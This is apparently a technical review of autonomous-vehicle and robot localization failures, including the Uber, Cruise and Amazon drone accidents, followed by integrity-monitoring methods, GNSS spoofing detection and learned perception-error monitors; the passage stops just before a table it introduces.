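On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software computed from then on.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
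|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
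| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary or assumed she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 3.6 m in 2.6 seconds, nearly the width of a lane on that road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

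The frequent changes in classification were a sign that the software could not identify the object. But the software treated each new classification as certain when it predicted the object's path, and it did not slow the car in response to the changes.

A second design choice removed the last chance to brake automatically. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or waited for the human operator to react. It also limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 72 km/h, and at that speed it covered 42 m in slightly more than two seconds. To stop in time, the software therefore had to predict the woman's path correctly at least two seconds before impact. It did so only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking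 until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber relied on the operator as the final safeguard. NTSB investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The investigators also criticized Uber for removing a second operator from its test cars and rarely checking whether operators were paying attention. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

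After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. Uber also ended the suppression period, allowed braking force to build up four times as fast, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber's engineers already knew the crash in detail when the company ran this test.

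### A pedestrian under a stopped car

Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, had a similar failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two outside investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

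The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. It stopped tracking her 2.0 seconds before hitting her and recognized her only intermittently after that. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, after detecting an unidentified obstacle in its path. It hit her at 30 km/h and ran over her.

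The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after many collisions. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 6 m at up to 12 km/h. Before the crash, it had been driving in the lane next to the kerb. A mapping error contributed to the decision to drive on. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* also lists an error about the car's own location among the causes that Exponent found.

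The car's body blocked the lidar's view of where the pedestrian lay, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because one wheel was spinning against her legs and the software registered the spinning as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it could have dragged her up to 30 m. She survived with serious injuries.

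Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from remote staff, because it had just lost track of a pedestrian and then hit something.

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 driving systems and said that the car would have remained stationary with the update (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). According to the report, the defect can occur when a pedestrian is low on the ground, and the first car threw the woman to the ground. Koopman, however, cites remote staff who saw her on the Cruise car's hood. If they were right, the update also needs to handle a person who is upright at first contact.

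### A crane raised after the morning scan

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The independent website NTSB Reports carries the NTSB's factual report on the first collision in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025).

Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops for obstacles, once in the morning and once around midday. That day they scanned at about 6:58 and found nothing in the way. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. The crane operator was still examining the damage when the second drone hit. Nobody was hurt, but both drones were substantially damaged and their batteries caught fire.

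The planned route was about 61 m above the ground, and the crane operator estimated the top of the boom at 60 m. Even if both figures were exact, a drone on that route would have had less than a metre of clearance. The operator estimated that the impacts happened lower, at 46 to 50 m, although the first drone's last recorded altitude was about 61 m.

The times are consistent with an outdated map, but the factual report states no cause. It was daylight, with 10 miles of visibility, but the report does not state whether the drones' own sensors detected the crane. According to FLYING, the MK30 is supposed to land safely when it meets an unexpected obstacle. Amazon briefly paused its Arizona service, but neither FLYING nor the factual report describes a technical fix.

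In a smaller accident a few weeks later, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a delivery. The FAA opened an inquiry. The cause is also undisclosed, and FLYING does not report whether the drone failed to detect the cable or misjudged its distance.

### Where the correct information was lost

| Accident | What the software got wrong | What happened to the evidence |
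|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | Orientation and altitude | Combined a correct radar distance with a wrong tilt |
| ispace lander | Altitude | Rejected a correct altimeter |
| Amazon drones, 2024 | Altitude | Trusted a faulty lidar reading |
| Ingenuity | Velocity | Had too few visual features |
| Uber car | The pedestrian's path | Detected her but discarded her earlier positions |
| Cruise car | Type of collision | Did not track the legs visible to a camera |
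| Amazon drones, 2025 | Possibly whether the route was clear | Undisclosed |

In four of the seven cases, a working sensor had supplied evidence against the false belief. Better sensors alone would probably not have prevented those accidents, because the software discarded or misused that evidence. The 2024 Amazon crashes provide the clearest argument for adding a sensor.

A well-calibrated pose covariance could have helped the two landers and perhaps Ingenuity, which misestimated their own position or motion. It would have done little for the Uber car, which located itself correctly but mispredicted a pedestrian's path.

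### Accidents that stay out of the record

These cases are a selected sample, so they cannot show how common such failures are. The NTSB did not investigate the Waco incident because it fell below the agency's threshold. A warehouse robot that scrapes a shelf is even less likely to be reported publicly. Space agencies and robotaxi companies also record far more data than most robot operators do, so investigators can reconstruct their accidents in unusual detail.

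False beliefs that cause no damage are even harder to find. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, said that if Schiaparelli's IMU had not saturated and the lander had touched down safely, the agency would probably have missed the mission's other weaknesses.

Uber's earlier record suggests that the fatal crash was unusual. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent bicycle-lane post that partly blocked its lane. In the other, the human operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

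Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that, with the defect, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

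## Can a robot tell from its own measurements that it is lost?

Schiaparelli and the ispace lander both carried sensors whose readings contradicted their estimated altitude. Any robot can check its estimate against its sensor readings without knowing its true position. Such checks detect many sudden faults but are poor at detecting errors that grow slowly or affect every sensor in the same way.

### Innovations over a time window

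The chi-squared gate tests one reading at a time, so it often misses a small error that persists. If the corridor robot's innovations have an expected variance of 150 cm² and a fault shifts every one of them by 20 cm, the average score rises from 1 to about 3.7 (1 + 400/150). The gate's 99% limit is 6.63, so the gate flags only about 17% of the faulty readings.

A windowed test adds up the scores of several recent readings. Without a fault, the sum of ten independent scores averages 10 and stays below 23.2 in 99% of cases. With the 20 cm shift, the sum averages 36.7, and the test detects the fault about 90% of the time. With a longer window, the test can detect a smaller shift but takes longer to respond.

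The test is partly circular because it divides by a variance that the filter itself supplies. If that variance is four times too large, the faulty readings in the example give an average sum of 9.2, slightly less than a healthy filter would produce. If it is four times too small, healthy readings give an average sum of 40 and the alarm sounds almost constantly. Raising the limit to stop these false alarms also makes the test less sensitive to real faults.

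### Errors that the filter absorbs

The test can miss a slowly growing error even if every variance is correct. Suppose a rangefinder's error grows by 2 cm with each reading as the sensor warms up, while the wheel odometry is accurate on average. The filter shifts its position estimate after every reading, so the innovation levels off at the growth per reading divided by the Kalman gain, which is 2 / 0.83, or 2.4 cm. That adds only 0.04 to each score. After 100 readings the position is wrong by 2 m, and the windowed sum still looks normal.

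In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin simulated this problem for an airliner that combined GPS with inertial sensors. They made the measured distance to one satellite drift at rates from 0.1 to 2 metres per second. At 2 m/s, the innovation (the difference between the measured distance and the filter's prediction) rose well above its expected range. At 0.2 m/s or less, it stayed within about one or two standard deviations, because the filter treated the drift as real movement.

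One remedy is to average the innovations over 10 and 30 minutes. When the error grew at 0.1 m/s, this method still took about 25 minutes to detect the fault, and by then the measured distance was off by about 150 m. The plotted simulations contained no random noise, so detection was easier than it would be in real flights. *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems* reports a test based on the error's rate of growth that detects the worst slow errors 40% sooner than earlier methods.

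### Alert limits and protection levels

Aviation engineers accept that some faults will go undetected and calculate how large an error those faults could cause. This calculation is part of integrity monitoring, their method for deciding when a navigation system is safe to use.

Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines the main terms. The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without a warning. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay before that warning. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit, though many definitions count only cases without a timely alarm. The true error is unknown during operation, so the software computes a protection level, which is a bound that the error should exceed only with the permitted probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the software marks the position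 unusable for that operation.

*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on satellite integrity monitoring, gives the requirements for one type of landing approach. If the position error exceeds the alert limits of 35 m vertically or 40 m horizontally, an alarm must sound within 6 seconds. The system may fail to do this in at most 2 of 10 million approaches. The vertical error must also be below 4 m 95% of the time. A system could meet this accuracy requirement and still be unsafe, because the requirement does not limit the size of the remaining 5% of errors.

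### Leaving out one measurement at a time

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks whether redundant measurements agree. In the chapter's simplest example, two sensors measure the same position, each with a standard deviation of 1. One reads 0 and the other reads 10. The best estimate is 5, but the readings differ by about seven times the standard deviation expected for their difference. At least one is therefore almost certainly faulty, but two readings are not enough to identify which.

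With more measurements, the software can test specific hypotheses, such as "sensor 1 is faulty". A method called solution separation calculates the position from all the measurements, then again without the suspect ones. If the two positions are too far apart, it raises an alarm.

Suppose the hospital robot has three independent measurements of its sideways position, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average of all three has a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, and the average of any two has 7.1 cm. The robot compares the three-sensor average with each two-sensor average and raises an alarm if any difference exceeds a threshold. Without a fault, each difference has a standard deviation of 4.1 cm, so keeping false alarms below 1 in 1,000 requires a threshold of 14.6 cm. A fault of 60 cm in one sensor moves the three-sensor average by 20 cm, which usually triggers the alarm. A fault of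 30 cm moves it by 10 cm and usually goes undetected.

The protection level PL has to cover the faults that pass. *Advanced RAIM* calculates it from the equation

2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = permitted risk,

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The full solution has a standard deviation of σ₀, and the solution without suspect k has σₖ. Tₖ is the alarm threshold, and pₖ is the probability of that fault.

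If each sensor has a fault probability of 0.1% and the permitted risk is 1 in 100,000, the protection level is 34 cm. Of this, 14.6 cm is the largest separation that passes the test, and the rest covers the error of the two-sensor solution. The hospital doorway leaves 20 cm on each side, so the robot should not drive through it on these measurements alone. If the required clearance were only three standard deviations, or 17 cm, the robot would have been allowed through.

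The bound applies no matter how slowly a fault grows, because the comparison solution never uses the faulty measurement. Lee and O'Laughlin point out that the averaged-innovation method has no such proof and needs very extensive simulation instead. However, solution separation also took about 25 minutes to detect the 0.1 m/s drift, and its protection levels were large. After the software excluded the faulty satellite, too few good ones remained in view, and the protection level rose to 1,700 m, well above the alert limit of 555 m. The aircraft could not have used the system for that type of approach for almost 45 minutes.

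### When faulty measurements agree

The protection level is only as reliable as the list of faults used to calculate it. Suppose an engineer took the positions of two of the robot's three sensors from the same wrong drawing, and both now have the same 60 cm error. The alarm would usually sound, but software that looks for a consistent subset of sensors would exclude the correct one, because the two faulty sensors agree with each other. If all three had the same error, the alarm would not sound.

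*Advanced RAIM*, a chapter on satellite navigation, calls a fault that affects several satellites of one system a wide fault. In the worst case, the faulty signals are consistent with a completely different position. The chapter reports two wide faults in GLONASS, the Russian system. Aviation deals with wide faults by using several satellite systems and assuming that no two will have one at the same time.

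The developers of WAAS, the US system that broadcasts GPS corrections and error bounds to aircraft, learned from experience how important the fault list is. An account of the project's lessons, published by the National Academies, identifies models of possible threats as the most important need and the one most lacking at first.

### Bounding the risk with mapped landmarks

A robot that locates itself by landmarks has more ways to fail than a satellite receiver. It can mistake a pedestrian for a mapped tree trunk, or a new post for an old one. Solution separation would need a separate Kalman filter for each combination of wrong matches, which is impractical even with few landmarks. *Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety* (Duenas Arana, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2019) instead uses one extended Kalman filter and a windowed innovation test.

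Their method first lists the combinations of wrong matches that could have occurred in the window. Suppose the window contains three scans with five landmarks each, and each match has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. There are 32,768 combinations of right and wrong matches, but the chance of three or more wrong matches is only about 5 in 10 million. The software can therefore examine just the fault-free case, the 15 single faults and the 105 pairs, and add a small allowance for the remaining combinations.

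For each combination, the method then looks for the most dangerous fault, which is of intermediate size because a small fault does little harm and a large one triggers the alarm. It first finds the direction of error that shifts the position estimate most for a given increase in the innovation sum. It then searches for the size of error in that direction that gives the highest probability of a large position error without an alarm.

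The method also covers faults from before the window, which may already have affected the filter's estimate. It treats the position estimate at the start of the window as possibly wrong and includes that error in the search for the worst case. The window can therefore stay short, so computation does not grow with the length of the drive.

Finally, the method adds up the risks. The probability of a dangerous, undetected error is at most

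Σ P(|e| > ℓ | H) · P(q < T | H) · P(H) + I,

where H is a combination of faults, e is the position error, ℓ is the alert limit, q is the innovation sum, T is its alarm threshold and I is the allowance for unexamined combinations. The first two probabilities can be multiplied because, for a given fault, the random parts of the position error and the innovation sum are independent.

Duenas Arana and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with a lidar range of 25 m and an alert limit of 1 m. The robot drove between landmarks 30 m apart, then 8 m apart. The calculated risk peaked where the spacing changed, because the landmarks in view there did not fix the robot's sideways position well. The shortest of three windows gave the highest risk because it allows the largest worst-case error from before the window.

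In a real recording with tree trunks as landmarks, the risk rose sharply when few trunks were in range. Reducing the lidar's range from 25 m to 20 m also raised the risk significantly. A filter's covariance would also grow where few trunks were in range, but it does not include the chance that a match is wrong.

These experiments calculated the risk and did not count actual failures. Counting failures this rare would take an impractical amount of driving. The calculation also assumes that wrong matches are independent, but in a corridor with identical doors, one mistake can produce five wrong matches in a row. If each match had a 0.1% fault probability, the method would calculate the chance of all five being wrong as 1 in 10¹⁵ and exclude that combination from the risk estimate.

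### Protection levels for cameras

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an aircraft that estimates its pose from camera images of the runway. A neural network finds the runway's four corners in each image, and the software calculates the pose that best fits them. A fault occurs when the network puts a corner in the wrong place, for example because it mistook another marking for that corner.

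Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two numbers to check for consistency. That is enough to monitor for one wrong corner but not two. Bruvik and colleagues show why some limit on the possible faults is unavoidable. If all the corners shift exactly as they would if the aircraft had moved, the calculated pose changes to match and the test detects nothing, so without any limit the protection level would be infinite.

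In simulation, with a typical error of one pixel and a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, the protection level at a distance of 2 km was more than 700 m along the flight path and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the protection level fell to less than 140 m along the path, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. Using more points on the runway also reduced it. At 1 km, the protection level along the path fell from over 400 m with 4 points to about 32 m with 20.

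The protection level is proportional to the network's estimate of its pixel error, so if that estimate is half the true error, the protection level is half as large as it should be. The fault probability is also uncertain. Satellite operators have years of records, but no comparable statistics exist for neural networks, so Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner is wrong in one of every 10,000 images. They plan to test the method on real runway images.

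### Protection levels for lidar

In *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) assume only that each lidar and inertial measurement has an error below a fixed limit, without assigning probabilities to the sensor noise. They then compute an ellipsoid meant to contain every pose that fits those limits. They took the limits from manufacturers' specifications and separate calibration recordings, and enlarged them to be safe.

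Their system allows for errors in its map, unlike the map-based filters described earlier, which treat the map as exact. It starts a new local map after the robot has travelled a set distance and includes the robot's pose uncertainty at that moment in all later bounds.

The table shows how often the true position lay inside each system's region, averaged over the recordings in three datasets. For the first three systems, the region should contain the true position 99.73% of the time. PALoc is a lidar system that estimates its covariance by optimization, and Brossard and colleagues' method allows for errors in the starting point of scan matching.

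| System | Wheeled robot (M2DGR) | Drone (NTU VIRAL) | Difficult sites (SubT-MRS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LIO2, three noise settings | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| PALoc, highest noise setting | 73.8% | 47.4% | 38.6% |
| Brossard and colleagues | 85.2% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| Zhu, Pan and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising Fast-LIO2's noise variance a thousandfold did not change its position coverage on these datasets. The method by Brossard and colleagues had fairly good coverage, but its average error on the drone flights was 12 m. The new system's error on those flights was 13 cm, compared with 8 cm for Fast-LIO2.

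Full coverage is useful only if the region is small enough. In an indoor test, the new system's actual error was about 0.3 m, but its bounds spanned 1.8 m on average, or about 0.9 m on either side of the estimate. That is far too wide for the hospital robot's doorway. Among the PALoc settings that reached full coverage, the smallest average span was 3.4 m.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed limits. It covers measurement noise, but not a scan that the software has matched to the wrong place. Part of the calculation is approximate, and Zhu, Pan and colleagues estimated the remaining error by random sampling, so the "deterministic" bound is partly empirical.

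### Tunnels and other unconstrained directions

Lidar scans taken in a straight, smooth tunnel look the same at every point along it. As in the bare corridor described earlier, a scan can show where the robot is across the tunnel but not along it, a problem engineers call degeneracy.

Software can detect degeneracy from the information matrix J introduced earlier, in which each matched point adds information at right angles to its surface. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue gives the information in the least constrained direction. In a perfect tunnel it would be zero, but software has to estimate the direction of each surface from noisy points. If those estimates are typically off by 2°, each point appears to contribute sin² 2°, or 0.12%, of its information to the lengthwise position. With 1,000 points and 3 cm of noise, the filter would calculate a lengthwise standard deviation of 2.7 cm from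 a single scan, although the walls provide no information about lengthwise position. If it treated 100 scans as independent, the standard deviation would fall below 3 mm.

A check for degeneracy therefore needs a threshold well above zero. When Zhu, Pan and colleagues' system finds a poorly constrained direction, it ignores the scan in that direction and keeps the wider bounds predicted from the inertial sensors. With this step, the system's bounds contained the true position 100% of the time in both a long corridor and a cave. Without it, they contained the true position 0% of the time in the corridor and 0.5% in the cave.

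The step makes the bounds more realistic but does not locate the robot. In a long enough tunnel, the lengthwise bound grows until the robot has to stop or find a landmark. Rønning and colleagues also found that geometric ambiguity explains very little of the overconfidence of lidar filters, so degeneracy checks leave most of it uncorrected.

### Does the whole scan fit the map?

Most localization software scores each lidar reading separately. A pose estimate that is 20 cm off can still score well, because many readings happen to fall near some wall on the map. *Misalignment Recognition Using Markov Random Fields with Fully Connected Latent Variables* (Akai, Morales and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that evaluates all the readings in a scan together.

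Their method sorts the readings into three classes: those aligned with the map, those misaligned with it, and those from objects that are not on the map, such as people. Each class has a typical pattern of distances to the nearest mapped surface. Aligned readings cluster near zero, misaligned ones spread out further, and those from unmapped objects can lie at any distance up to a maximum.

A single reading is weak evidence. With the paper's settings, a distance of 5 cm is only 1.4 times as likely for an aligned reading as for a misaligned one, so the method links every reading to every other. Its rules do not allow aligned and misaligned readings in the same scan, but readings from unmapped objects can occur with either. The software repeatedly updates each reading's class probabilities from those of the others until they settle. It reports a failure if there is more than a 50% chance that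 at least 10% of the readings, not counting those from unmapped objects, are misaligned.

Akai and colleagues tested the method on 2,394 good and 2,394 bad poses, using simulated scans of five indoor spaces. A pose counted as bad if it was off by more than 20 cm or 2°. The average bad pose was off by only 23 cm, and about 40% of the readings came from unmapped objects. The method classified more than 95% of the poses correctly and did better than six alternatives, including a neural network.

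Half of these test poses were bad. A working robot would encounter far fewer bad poses, so most of its alarms could be false. The method also cannot detect a wrong pose if the scan still fits the map there. It would miss a robot that mistakes one of two identical doorways for the other, or one whose position estimate is 3 m too far along a bare corridor.

### Deliberately false signals

Deception is the hardest case because an attacker can make false measurements agree. In satellite spoofing, counterfeit signals cause a receiver to calculate a wrong position. Sansoni and Tosetti cite safety bulletins from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency about spoofing that has led aircraft dangerously off course. The position calculated by an aircraft's inertial navigation can drift far from the true one during such an attack because the software keeps adjusting it with false satellite data.

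Comparing the satellite signals with each other may not reveal the attack, since counterfeit signals can agree with each other just as signals affected by a wide fault can. Comparing them with the filter's prediction can reveal a sudden jump, but this test has to tolerate some gradual disagreement because inertial sensors and odometry normally drift. A false position that changes gradually can look like a correction of that drift, and the filter then includes it in its estimate, as it did with the rangefinder's error. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) cites research showing that such attacks can mislead even production-grade systems that combine several sensors.

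The main defence is a sensor unaffected by the attack. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes a method that combines a phone's inertial sensors with its satellite receiver in a Kalman filter. The method compares the innovations with their usual distribution, and its developers tested it on three phones in several spoofing scenarios. For cars, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes methods that predict the car's movement from its speed, steering and acceleration, then compare it with the movement implied by the satellite positions.

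In *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2016) tested an inertial monitor against the worst-case attack they could derive. They simulated a Boeing 747 on final approach and an attacker who tracks its position. They conclude that the attacker could defeat the monitor only with unrealistically accurate tracking and no delay. Inertial sensors register the aircraft's small, unpredictable movements immediately, so false signals that do not match those movements produce large innovations (differences between measured and predicted values). The result applies to aircraft-grade sensors, which are much less noisy than those on a cheap drone.

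A second sensor helps reveal errors only while it stays independent of the first. If the filter uses satellite positions to correct its estimate of a gyroscope's bias, a false position also corrupts the prediction based on the gyroscope. Lee and O'Laughlin simulated a system in which the filter did not correct the inertial unit, so the unit's own solution remained available for comparison.

An inertial sensor also drifts, so it becomes a weaker check the longer an attack lasts. References with a fixed position do not drift. A robot can match its lidar scans to a surveyed map, and some researchers use secured roadside equipment to check a car's satellite position. However, false light pulses can make a lidar register objects that are not there. The robot can check the lidar against a camera or wheel odometry, provided that the attack does not affect both. A drone over open water may have no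 fixed reference, and the drift of its inertial sensors then determines how small a gradual deception it can detect.

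## Can a separate monitor predict when perception will fail?

Innovation tests and RAIM check whether a robot's measurements agree with each other or with its estimate. A separate monitor checks for signs that have accompanied errors before, such as glare in a camera image or jitter in a velocity estimate. It usually uses only the perception software's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need the internal features that probes on VGGT use or an agent's reports on its own progress. However, its developers need a way to find out when the software was wrong.

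### A better sensor labels the errors

Suppose a hospital has twenty robots that each detect obstacles with two cameras, and one robot also has a depth sensor. When its cameras and depth sensor give different results for a patch of floor, that robot can record a camera error without human help. A neural network can learn from these records which parts of an image tend to cause errors, and the other nineteen robots can then use the network without a depth sensor.

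In *IVOA* (2019), Rabiee and Biswas built such a monitor for a wheeled robot with a Kinect depth sensor. Stereo vision software classified points on the floor ahead as clear or blocked. Checking each result against the Kinect gave the point one of four labels: correctly clear, correctly blocked, missed obstacle or false obstacle. The monitor, a neural network, learned to predict this label from a small patch of the camera image around the point. Distinguishing the two errors is useful because a missed obstacle can cause a collision, while a false one causes a needless stop.

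The data came from 1.4 km of indoor and outdoor driving and included about 6 million image patches. The network also estimated its own uncertainty by processing each patch 20 times with different internal units switched off at random. Its average accuracy over the four labels was about 90% on all test patches and more than 96% when the most uncertain 30% were excluded. But a robot may still have to drive over the floor shown in the excluded patches.

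Most of the errors the network predicted involved reflections, glare, or dark strips at the bottom of walls. The test drives were separate from the training drives but covered the same types of floor. Strong sunlight interferes with the Kinect, so it could not label errors on bright days.

The labels also contain any errors that the two sensors share. If the cameras and the Kinect both miss a glass door, the software labels the floor there "correctly clear", and the network learns to treat such doors as safe.

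### Giving unreliable image features less weight

*IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) showed that predicted errors can also improve a pose estimate. It modifies ORB-SLAM, which tracks distinctive points across camera images and finds the poses that best explain them. A point's reprojection error is the distance in the image between where it is detected and where the estimated pose and map predict it will be. ORB-SLAM treats these errors as equally likely everywhere in the image, but they tend to be larger on reflections or on the robot's own moving shadow.

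To collect training data, the robot ran ORB-SLAM and recorded the reprojection errors. A lidar-based SLAM system processed the same drives, and the software discarded every frame in which the two systems' pose estimates differed too much. A network then learned from the remaining frames to predict a score c between 0 and 1 for every pixel, with higher scores for less reliable regions.

During operation, the software selects fewer points from high-cost regions. It also limits how strongly each point can pull on the pose estimate, to a fraction

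(1 − c) / (1 + c)

of the usual maximum. A point with a cost of 0.1 keeps 82% of its maximum pull, while one with a cost of 0.8 keeps 11%.

| Recordings | Position error, ORB-SLAM | Position error, IV-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a campus | 9.2% | 5.9% | 357 m | 621 m |
| Simulated car | 18.2% | 12.3% | 313 m | 450 m |
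| EuRoC (drone flights) | 5.6% | 4.7% | – | – |
| KITTI (road driving) | 0.77% | 0.77% | – | – |

The benefit was largest in difficult scenes. KITTI has few of these, and ORB-SLAM never lost track on KITTI. The campus data (about 7 km of driving) and the simulation data (about 60 km) were designed to include glare, shadows and moving objects. Training and test drives came from the same range of conditions.

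On two simulated drives with fast turns, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM, because it rejected unreliable points and could not find enough others. ORB-SLAM kept tracking with the unreliable points but had large position errors. Losing track may be safer for a robot, because it is easier to detect than a position error.

### A general method, and an unfamiliar neighbourhood

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) turned these two systems into a general method. A robot can label its errors by comparing sensors, as in IVOA, or by comparing estimates made at different times, as in IV-SLAM. If no better sensor is available, a slower but more accurate algorithm can process the recordings afterwards. Developers have to retrain the monitor when they change the perception software, although small changes may require only fine-tuning.

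The monitor can use frequent small errors to learn which conditions are dangerous, so training it does not require many serious failures. For example, a moving shadow spoils some image points in many frames but causes a tracking failure only when most of the points lie on the shadow.

Rabiee and Biswas also tested a monitor for GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from two cameras. They trained GA-Net and the monitor network in a simulated city, then tested them there and in a simulated neighbourhood not used for training. They counted a depth error of more than 1 m as a failure. For comparison, they trained three copies of GA-Net and used the disagreement between them as a warning.

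| Method | Precision, city | Recall, city | Precision, neighbourhood | Recall, neighbourhood | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | 63% | 87% | 62% | 82% | 17 ms |
| Three copies of GA-Net | 66% | 85% | 67% | 83% | 245 ms |

The monitor performed only slightly worse in the unfamiliar neighbourhood, but the change of setting was mild because both places came from the same simulator and used the same virtual cameras.

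The percentages also appear to be averages over failures and non-failures, because another method that predicted almost no failures still had a recall of 50%. A recall of 82% could therefore mean that the monitor caught 70% of failures and cleared 94% of good pixels.

Later work has reduced the need for advance training. In *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) estimate each landmark's reliability during operation from how well several views of it agree. On the EuRoC dataset, this reduced position error by about 24% and rotation error by about 42% compared with fixed uncertainty settings.

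### Jitter in the velocity estimate

A monitor can also check only the estimator's output, without using the sensor data. Lanegger and colleagues do this with a drone's estimated velocity. Most of the variation in the estimate is slow, below about 3 Hz (three cycles per second). When the IMU and another sensor disagree, successive readings can pull the estimate back and forth, which adds fast jitter.

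Their method takes the velocity estimates from the last second, separates the variation by frequency and adds up the power above a cut-off:

P = Σ S(f) Δf, for all frequencies f above the cut-off.

Here S(f) is the power per hertz at frequency f, and Δf is the spacing between the frequencies. The monitor raises an alarm if P exceeds a threshold. The best threshold corresponds to a steady oscillation with an amplitude of about 2 cm/s for a lidar-based estimator and about 3 mm/s for a camera-based one.

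Lanegger and colleagues collected 23 minutes of outdoor flight data from a drone with three estimators. They had no reliable record of the drone's true velocity, so they derived most labels from agreement among the estimators. When two estimators' velocities were within 0.2 m/s of each other over a tenth of a second, they labelled both healthy, and they labelled the third faulty if it differed from both by more than that. They labelled the data by hand where several estimators had clearly drifted. The labelled data contained about 17 minutes of healthy estimates and 1.5 minutes of faulty ones.

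| Estimator | Sensor combined with the IMU | Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLIO | Lidar | 25 Hz | 84% | 58% |
| RoVIO | Camera | 10 Hz | 71% | 60% |
| RIO | Radar | 25 Hz | 61% | 51% |

The paper's abstract gives a recall of 51% to 58%, slightly below the detailed result for RoVIO. The researchers chose these cut-offs and thresholds using the labelled failures, so performance on new flights could be lower. They also tried setting both from healthy data alone, allowing false alarms in 1.5% of healthy time. Precision and recall were then 86% and 57% for DLIO, 84% and 45% for RoVIO, and 58% and 53% for RIO. Using only healthy data is useful because healthy flights are much easier to collect than failures.

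The method often misses slow drift and complete sensor dropouts, which cause little jitter. RoVIO tends to drift gradually, which probably explains its lower recall with the second method. On another flight, where the true position was known, the monitor classified RoVIO's condition correctly 85% of the time. It also raised false alarms around take-off, probably because the IMU bias estimates had not yet settled.

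The labels would have marked a correct camera estimate as faulty if the lidar and radar estimators had drifted in the same way. The drone flew slowly, averaging 0.14 m/s in the healthy data. Faster flight adds power at high frequencies even when the estimate is right, so it could cause more false alarms.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Faulty estimates made up 8% of the labelled flight time (1.5 of 18.5 minutes), far more than a working robot should experience. A monitor with 55% recall and 72% precision, roughly the middle of the results above, would correctly flag 0.83 of the 1.5 faulty minutes. It would also raise 0.32 minutes of false alarms, which is 1.9% of the 17 healthy minutes.

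The next table applies the same recall and false alarm rate to 1,000 minutes of operation with fewer failures.

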